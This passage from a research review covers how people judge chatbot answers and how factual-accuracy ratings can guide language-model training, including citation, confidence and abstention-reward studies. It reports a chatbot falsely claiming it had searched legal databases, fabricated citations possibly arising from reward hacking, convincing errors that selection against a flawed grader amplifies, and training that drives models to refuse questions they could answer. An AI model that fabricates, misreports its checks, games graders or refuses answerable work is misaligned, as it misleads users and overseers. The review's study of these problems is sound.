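Choosing among experts is harder, since a layperson usually can't judge their claims directly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments by qualified people, signs of bias, and track records. A layperson can check an expert's track record when specialised claims later become easy to verify. For example, people who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Goldman also warns that agreement means little if the experts are just following one another, which is the same problem that copied websites cause for truth discovery.

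Magnus considers five strategies for judging a source and finds that most of them fail with chatbots. One is to ask whether the source sounds like an expert. This works fairly well with people, because someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually learns some physics too, but a language model can produce the style without the knowledge. Another is to ask whether the answer is plausible, which can still expose bad answers. For example, in a reply to Magnus, ChatGPT listed William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the namesakes of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which anyone can reject from the name alone. But a plausible answer may be only a guess, and it may come without a warning that it is one.

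A reader can also test a source on facts they already know. A person who gets these right probably knows more, since it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. The test is less reliable for ChatGPT, which could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then get a closely related thesis wrong. The remaining strategies are to rely on established authorities, which Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be, and to compare several sources. Comparing chatbots with each other adds little, and a reader who consults better sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

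The examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and part of the argument is out of date. Magnus says that quoting a source properly means looking it up, which that version could not do. Current chatbots can search, and readers can open the pages they cite. Magnus also objects that no single reliability figure could cover a chatbot, since its accuracy depends on the version, the subject and the wording of the question. The audits described earlier confirm this, but it seems to be a reason to use narrower figures rather than none. For example, a figure for one version's answers about voting rules could still be a good reason to believe its next answer on that subject.

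### Is a track record enough?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), a LessWrong essay, argues that text from a language model lacks what makes an assertion useful to other people. Someone who asserts something stakes their reputation on it, and others can remember how often they were right on each subject. Listeners can also ask follow-up questions and trace a claim back to its first witness. Suppose David thinks a group should exclude Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has one witness instead of two. A chatbot's summary of what "people say" about Alice would hide their shared source.

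Some readers replied that the author often doesn't matter. One said that a number disproving a famous conjecture in arithmetic is just as valuable if a machine found it, because anyone can verify it, whereas a collection of interviews with Vietnam War veterans is worthless if a machine made them up. Another reply was that a model's advice is worth reading if the model has given better advice than human experts on similar questions.

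The second reply seems right for most factual questions. Magnus accepts that we can reasonably believe a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although no person has told us so. A trust rating works the same way, since it depends on how often similar answers were correct and not on anyone's sincerity. But a track record can't replace a witness to something nobody else saw, and it gives the reader nobody to hold responsible for an error.

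Questioning a chatbot about its answers is also less useful than it seems. In 2023 two American lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not search. A citation may be more useful than this kind of reassurance because the reader can check it without relying on the chatbot.

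### Higher trust and better-placed trust

An experiment can easily show that citations make people trust answers more, but more trust is an improvement only if the answers deserve it. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, uses two terms from signal detection theory to separate better judgment from greater trust. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound answers from unsound ones, and the criterion is how readily the reader trusts answers in general.

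Suppose people read answers in one of three versions and decide whether to accept each one. A decision is right if they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one.

| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions if 50% of answers are correct | Right decisions if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Design X | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
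| Design Y | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

If half the answers are correct, Design X raises overall acceptance from 50% to 70% without improving decisions, because readers accept more correct and incorrect answers alike. Design Y leaves overall acceptance at 50% but makes readers much better at choosing which answers to accept. Researchers who measured only average trust would conclude that only Design X worked.

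The share of right decisions isn't enough either, as the last column shows. When 90% of the answers are correct, X does slightly better than Y, but a reader who accepted every answer would do better than both. So an experiment needs to include correct and wrong answers, assign the versions at random, and report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately.

A reader who opens the cited page can discover that the chatbot misread it, but not that the page itself is false. A test that included only misreadings would therefore overstate how well citations protect readers. Participants may also check more carefully than usual if an experimenter has just asked them to judge an answer. To measure normal behavior, researchers have to record whether people open sources during an ordinary task.

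### Do citations help?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers attached zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant pages found by a Google search, while others saw citations to pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

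Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though the effect was small. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points to trust, but random citations reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving about 0.13.

Participants rarely looked at the citations. They moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). Those who did tended to trust the answer less. This could mean that checking lowered their trust or that doubtful readers were more likely to check. The experiment can't show whether trust was better placed, because nobody graded the answers.

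A larger experiment found that reference links raised people's trust in AI search answers even when the links were broken or invented. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people representative of American adults. The nine topics included vaccine schedules and gun control. Links increased both trust and willingness to share the text, and valid links had no more effect than broken or invented ones. The increase was larger among people with less education. The result doesn't show that people believed more false answers, because the text beside a broken link can still be true.

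People also rarely check references outside experimental websites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) observed people using several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates of checking, with about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. Satisfaction was high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI. Most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources. This is compatible with the low rates of checking above. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, although they left most answers unchecked.

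Citations can improve judgement when readers see the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that showed, in a floating window, the analysis steps behind a claim about a data set. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, but there was no evidence that citations did better than showing the program code. In another, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the code, probably because the window was easier to follow than code. Together these results follow the pattern of Design Y, although they come from separate experiments and concern ratings of accuracy, not decisions with consequences.

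Evidence from ordinary factual questions is also mildly encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were given. Warren and colleagues report that people in that research who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones.

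### Does stated confidence help?

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can judge answers without a rating. They tested 301 people and told them not to look anything up. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly. The models' own confidence scores, calculated from token probabilities, had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' scores therefore contained useful information that their explanations did not convey.

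In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their actual confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. Readers trusted the more confident wording more, as they should if the wording reflects real confidence. They also trusted longer explanations more, but length did not help them recognise correct answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence.

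The researchers then simulated an honest chatbot by keeping only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence score. In these trials, readers' estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matching wording to confidence helps readers judge when to trust an answer, although no participant used a chatbot that always did so.

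Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A reader who can search or ask a specialist could make more use of the warning.

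Even a phrase that faithfully conveys a model's confidence score will mislead the reader if the score is inflated. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have had mixed results. Li and Aral coloured parts of the text green for high confidence and orange for low confidence. The colouring made people trust the text less, and Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. But participants saw either orange alone or both colours, never green alone, so the experiment doesn't show that marking only high confidence would lower trust.

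*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment with 400 people on logic problems and numerical estimates. It tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help participants rely on the advice more appropriately. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision.

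Warren and colleagues ran the largest test, with 5,151 people. Each person saw a correct or incorrect answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with either one of several confidence or source indicators or none. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but only until they learned whether the answer was correct. This is understandable, since a rating is of little use by then. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

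A percentage can also mean different things to different readers. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. An answer in which 17 of 20 claims are true is 85% accurate in the second sense, but it certainly contains errors. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. A chatbot's confidence percentage should therefore have a label explaining what it measures.

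### Making answers easier to check

If people rarely open links, a chatbot could show the evidence in the answer itself. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes that the chatbot find an original source, quote it exactly beside the claim and name its author. A click would open the full document with the quotation highlighted, and a cheap model would check that the chatbot had copied the words correctly. The chatbot would label any conclusions of its own as inferences. No test of this proposal has been reported.

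For example, if asked how old George Harrison was when "Wonderwall Music" was released, the chatbot would quote his date of birth and the release date, and mark "he was 25" as an inference. A reader could then check the dates against the source and check the subtraction separately.

The main objection is that many questions have no quotable answer, because they call for a summary or an original explanation. Under the proposal, the chatbot can write the explanation first, check each claim against the sources, and still show the passages alongside. Copyright is another obstacle. One commenter found that Claude's instructions limited quotations from web sources to fewer than 15 words, which is often too short to show the context.

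The GopherCite study showed that the choice of quotation matters, but did not test whether quotations helped readers catch wrong answers. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence they could open within the page than with evidence behind an external link. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared full source texts, retrieved passages and model explanations as aids for people checking extracted data. It found preliminary evidence that people more often misjudged when to rely on the AI if the answers were complex. A single quotation is also least likely to be enough for complex answers.

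Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a button that would show a claim beside the passage it cites, and a tool that would trace a claim back through its citations to the original evidence. The second could reveal that two apparently independent sources both rely on the same source. Both are untested designs.

An exact quotation can still come from a false source. A chatbot could quote Thomas Germain's blog post about his hot-dog championship word for word. It could also quote the symptoms of bixonimania from a paper but leave out the sentence saying that the paper was made up. Opening the full paper would help readers catch that omission. To check the blog post, they have to leave the page and find out what others say about Germain and the event. Professional fact-checkers use this method, called lateral reading, to judge unfamiliar sources.

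Searching elsewhere can also backfire. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments in which people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Someone who searches for the exact words of a new false story may find mostly other sites that repeat it. Lateral reading therefore depends on asking good questions and recognising good sources.

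Language models could suggest those questions. Zhang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, describes evaluations at TREC in which systems did this for news articles. For the 2025 evaluation, experts researched each article on the open web and listed the questions a careful reader should ask, weighted by importance. The best system covered about a third of the weighted questions on average. Finding documents was less of a problem once a system had a good question. These scores measure agreement with experts, so they don't show whether the suggestions help readers judge articles better.

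Kubsch argues that the most durable protection is the reader's own habit of checking, because help built into one chatbot disappears when the reader uses another. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it. Kubsch also acknowledges that checking everything would use up the time the chatbot was supposed to save, so readers need to decide which answers to check.

A calibrated trust rating could help readers decide whether to check an answer. Suppose acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour, and a two-minute check always catches errors. Checking an answer rated 95% saves 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, which is more than the check takes, but checking one rated 98% saves only 1.2 minutes. If a quotation beside the claim cuts the check to one minute, both answers are worth checking. If that one-minute check catches only half of the errors, as it might when the source itself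 could be false, it saves 1.5 minutes on the first answer and 0.6 on the second, so only the first is worth checking.

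## Can a rating of factual accuracy guide the training of a language model?

Developers can use ratings to train a model as well as to check its answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Errors in the scores therefore affect which answers the model learns to give.

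Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, asked for research on how people should do this grading. He wanted a procedure that takes a piece of text and its context, such as a search snippet and the query behind it, and scores the text numerically for factual accuracy. People must be able to carry out the procedure, and different people should reach the same score, apart from a few unavoidable judgement calls. Choosing text with high scores should also do more good than choosing it by other procedures.

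This last requirement is the hardest to test, because a procedure that works on ordinary text may fail once a model has been trained to score well on it. Hilton expected this to happen eventually, in line with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people start optimising for it. Getting graders to agree is also difficult, since people with different politics may score the same statement differently. Hilton suggested designing the procedure first, because most statements are not politically sensitive and Wikipedia shows that clear rules can earn wide trust. One reader replied that a model trained on biased scores would tell people what they would have concluded anyway.

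### Truthful AI and WebGPT

Hilton named two starting points. The first was *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report by Owain Evans and colleagues. It introduced the idea of a "negligent falsehood", a statement that an AI system makes when it could feasibly have known that the statement was unacceptably likely to be false. Repeating Thomas Germain's hot-dog victory based on one blog post would probably count, while repeating a rare error from a good encyclopaedia probably would not. The report outlines a way to identify such statements, but Hilton thought the method needed to be much more precise before anyone could use it for grading.

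The second was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI built in 2021. It searched the web, collected quotations and used them to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human graders compared pairs of answers, checked them against the quotations and chose the one they preferred. Another model learned to predict their preferences. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the preference model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

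These preferences reflect usefulness as well as accuracy, so they don't measure how often the answers were true. WebGPT's developers also warned that a capable model could pick sources that graders find convincing, even if those sources don't represent the evidence fairly.

### Dunn's adversarial tests

Soren Dunn took up Hilton's request in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*. Dunn first tried WebGPT's grading procedure and found that many of the verdicts were ambiguous or misleading. The procedure let graders count common sense and common knowledge as support, and Dunn dropped both because they vary so much between people.

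Dunn then wrote four procedures, using guides for fact-checkers, Wikipedia's guidelines and interviews with reference librarians. The procedures treat major news organisations as credible on current events but less so on science, where a grader should prefer specialised encyclopaedias or meta-analyses. The aim was to stop false claims from passing, even if some true ones failed.

1. The answer must cite one reputable source.
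2. The same, with stricter requirements for what counts as reputable.
3. The answer must cite several reputable sources.
4. The answer must cite several reputable sources, and the grader must find another.

Dunn set out to write false answers that would pass, and succeeded with all four procedures. Dunn passed the strictest one by answering the question "Is precognition real?" with "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition". Precognition is the supposed paranormal ability to know about events before they happen. Dunn found direct or indirect support for the answer in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a dictionary of the unexplained, a CBC news article and two books by academics at respectable institutions.

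One reason it passed is that a source can discuss a claim without endorsing it. The CBC article's headline calls the result an "impossible finding" that triggered a revolution in psychology, which is far from conclusive proof. Dunn counted a source as support if a grader could reasonably read it that way, because a grader who doesn't know the subject might. Rashkin and colleagues' stricter standard fails an answer for changing even a slight detail, so it would reject "conclusively" unless a source made an equally strong claim.

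The search results were also one-sided. Dunn suspects that people who believe in the paranormal use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, so a search for it mostly finds writing by believers. The grader's extra source then comes from the same group of writers as the sources in the answer. Several of these sources may also rely on the same experiments, in which case they are not independent. Preferring meta-analyses doesn't solve the problem either, because those on precognition generally show small positive effects, as Dunn notes. Telling graders to also look for the best evidence against a claim might have caught this answer, but Dunn didn't test that.

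Dunn considers these results evidence against "debate", a proposed safety method in which two copies of an AI system argue until their disagreement comes down to one simple claim that a person can judge. If people can't judge simple claims reliably, the method fails at its last step. But Dunn's grader worked alone, while in a debate the opposing copy could point out that the sources are one-sided.

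The tests don't measure how often graders would make such mistakes, because Dunn built the examples by hand to find weaknesses. Answers like these may be rare in ordinary use, but training can make them more common if graders give them high scores.

### What selection does to a rating

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, 25% contain obvious errors, and 5% are false but come with convincing quotations. If the correct answers are rated 0.8, the obvious errors 0.3 and the convincing errors 0.9, the AUROC is a respectable 0.83, because only one wrong answer in six is rated above the correct ones.

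Now suppose the model writes n independent answers to each question and shows the one with the highest rating, as WebGPT did with 64. It shows a convincing error whenever at least one of the n answers is of that kind, and an obvious error only if all of them are. The probability of showing a wrong answer is therefore

(1 − 0.95ⁿ) + 0.25ⁿ

| Answers to choose from | Average rating of the answer shown | Answers shown that are wrong |
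|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.86 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.90 | 96% |

The average rating keeps rising, but the answers improve only at first and then get much worse. If convincing errors were rated the same as correct answers, the share of wrong answers would level off at about 7% (5 out of 75), and if they were rated lower, it would fall almost to zero. So a rating used for selection has to be higher for correct answers than for the most convincing errors. AUROC barely reflects this because such errors are rare.

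Selection would probably do less damage in practice than in the table, because real answers to the same question are not independent. WebGPT's rating evidently didn't fail this badly, although the people who judged the results could have been fooled in the same way as the graders. Unlike selection, training can also make the model produce convincing errors more than 5% of the time.

Fake citations may be an example of this. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% after the first stage of training and 56.7% after later stages. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the fully trained models but not in the early versions overall. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated output by the surface features of its citations, without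 checking whether the sources existed. It scored the fully trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

A developer who used such a scorer as a reward would therefore encourage fake citations. But the study doesn't show that the models learned to fabricate citations this way. They may instead have become better at following instructions, including instructions to cite something. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive was greatest, and it didn't. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring whether fabrication changes.

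Pass-or-fail grades can hide further differences. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) warns that training can change a model in ways that its judge's verdicts don't show. For example, if a judge grades answers 0, 0.5 or 1 but the reward treats both lower grades as a fail, a half-right answer gets the model no more reward than a bad one.

### Scoring rules that allow abstention

As explained earlier, tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing, however accurate the grading. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence target t in each question and scoring the reply as follows:

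- a correct answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t)

This is a rescaled version of the abstention score described earlier, so, as before, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

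Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They also want it in the main tests that developers use to compare models, because a few separate hallucination tests will not outweigh the main ones.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested the proposal on 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The table compares the models' scores with and without this check.

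| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It also improved scores when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so the penalty doesn't have to be stated for the check to be worthwhile. Without the check, Grok 4 did adjust when the penalty was stated, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.02 when it was hidden. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

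Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Some errors also do more harm than others. For example, a wrong figure for a lift's capacity is much worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A model that follows stated confidence targets well may still choose badly when nobody states one.

### Results of training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B answering CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents.

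| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining more than halved the wrong answers and produced more correct ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 gives the best balance, but they judge this by the same rule they used in training, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. If the rule deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score 3.1 per 100 questions and the one trained with 0 would score −1.6. The best reward therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

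The quality of the grading mattered even more. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that graded answers during training, the model being trained learned to abstain almost always. Its published scores imply that it answered wrongly 3.6% of the time and almost never correctly. Rule-based graders often reject correct answers because of their wording, and a model penalized for correct answers will learn to stop giving them.

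Wei and colleagues also had three different language models grade the final results, and the outcome was similar each time. This is some evidence that the trained model had not just learned to score well with one grader, although the three graders may share weaknesses.

A fixed reward treats a confident error and a hesitant one alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

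reward for answering = ±1 − 0.5 × (c − z)²

Here c is the average probability of the answer's tokens, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for a wrong answer is −1.41 if c is 0.9 and −1.05 if c is 0.3. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the question. If the model abstains on one of eight attempts and six of the other seven are wrong, the reward for abstaining is about 0.46. If six of the seven are right, it is about −0.46.

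Zhang and colleagues report that the accuracy of the answers given was higher than with TruthRL in all six combinations of model and data set. Their averages also let us work out how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
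| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if errors do serious harm. Calibration error was also 31% lower on average than in the untrained models, but it was still between 0.13 and 0.35, so a developer would need to rescale the confidence scores before showing them to anyone.

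Abstaining is also more useful when the model explains why. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a small model an extra reward if it correctly identifies what information an unanswerable question is missing. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, so model size may matter too.

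The experiments by Wei, Zhang and their colleagues used short answers that were either right or wrong. In a long answer, a model can also avoid errors by saying less or being vague, as the model trained by Band and colleagues did in some biographies. A reward based on automatic claim checking would therefore also have to count missing facts.

### Models that stop answering

A penalty for errors can teach a model to refuse everything. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a refusal scores 0. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on a third of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, it averages 0.6 points on each easy question it answers and −1.8 on each hard one. Averaged over all questions, it scores −1 by answering everything, 0.2 by answering only the easy ones, and 0 by refusing everything. Total refusal therefore achieves most of the possible improvement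 over answering everything, and it is simpler to learn because the model doesn't have to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that training can get stuck this way under certain conditions. Once a model rarely answers, it has few chances to earn a reward for a correct answer, so it hardly learns that some answers would earn one. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but its effect weakens at the same rate as the reward's. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, so the training appears to be going well. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A larger model later recovered, but they ran that test only once.

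One proposal is to train the model to answer every question and state its confidence, c. The model earns a reward for being correct, plus 1 − (c − z)², a form of the Brier score in which z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The developer chooses a confidence threshold only when the system goes into use. In experiments, this method increased the number of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration.

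He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead train the model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. In an earlier, failed attempt, the model behaved the same way whatever the target. They trace this to a common training method that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a question are wrong and four abstain. The rewards are −1 and 0 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and −9 and 0 if it is 9, but the method converts both pairs to −1 and +1. The model therefore can't learn to be more careful when the penalty is larger.

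He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Large penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than not answering, because it multiplies all the rewards for a given target by the same positive number.

A model with 4 billion parameters then did respond to the target. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%. It did not learn to decline every question, perhaps because many training questions came with low targets that made answering worthwhile. But its accuracy was 9 points below the 90% target, so a developer who needs 90% accuracy can't rely on the instruction alone and would have to check the model's answers on graded questions.
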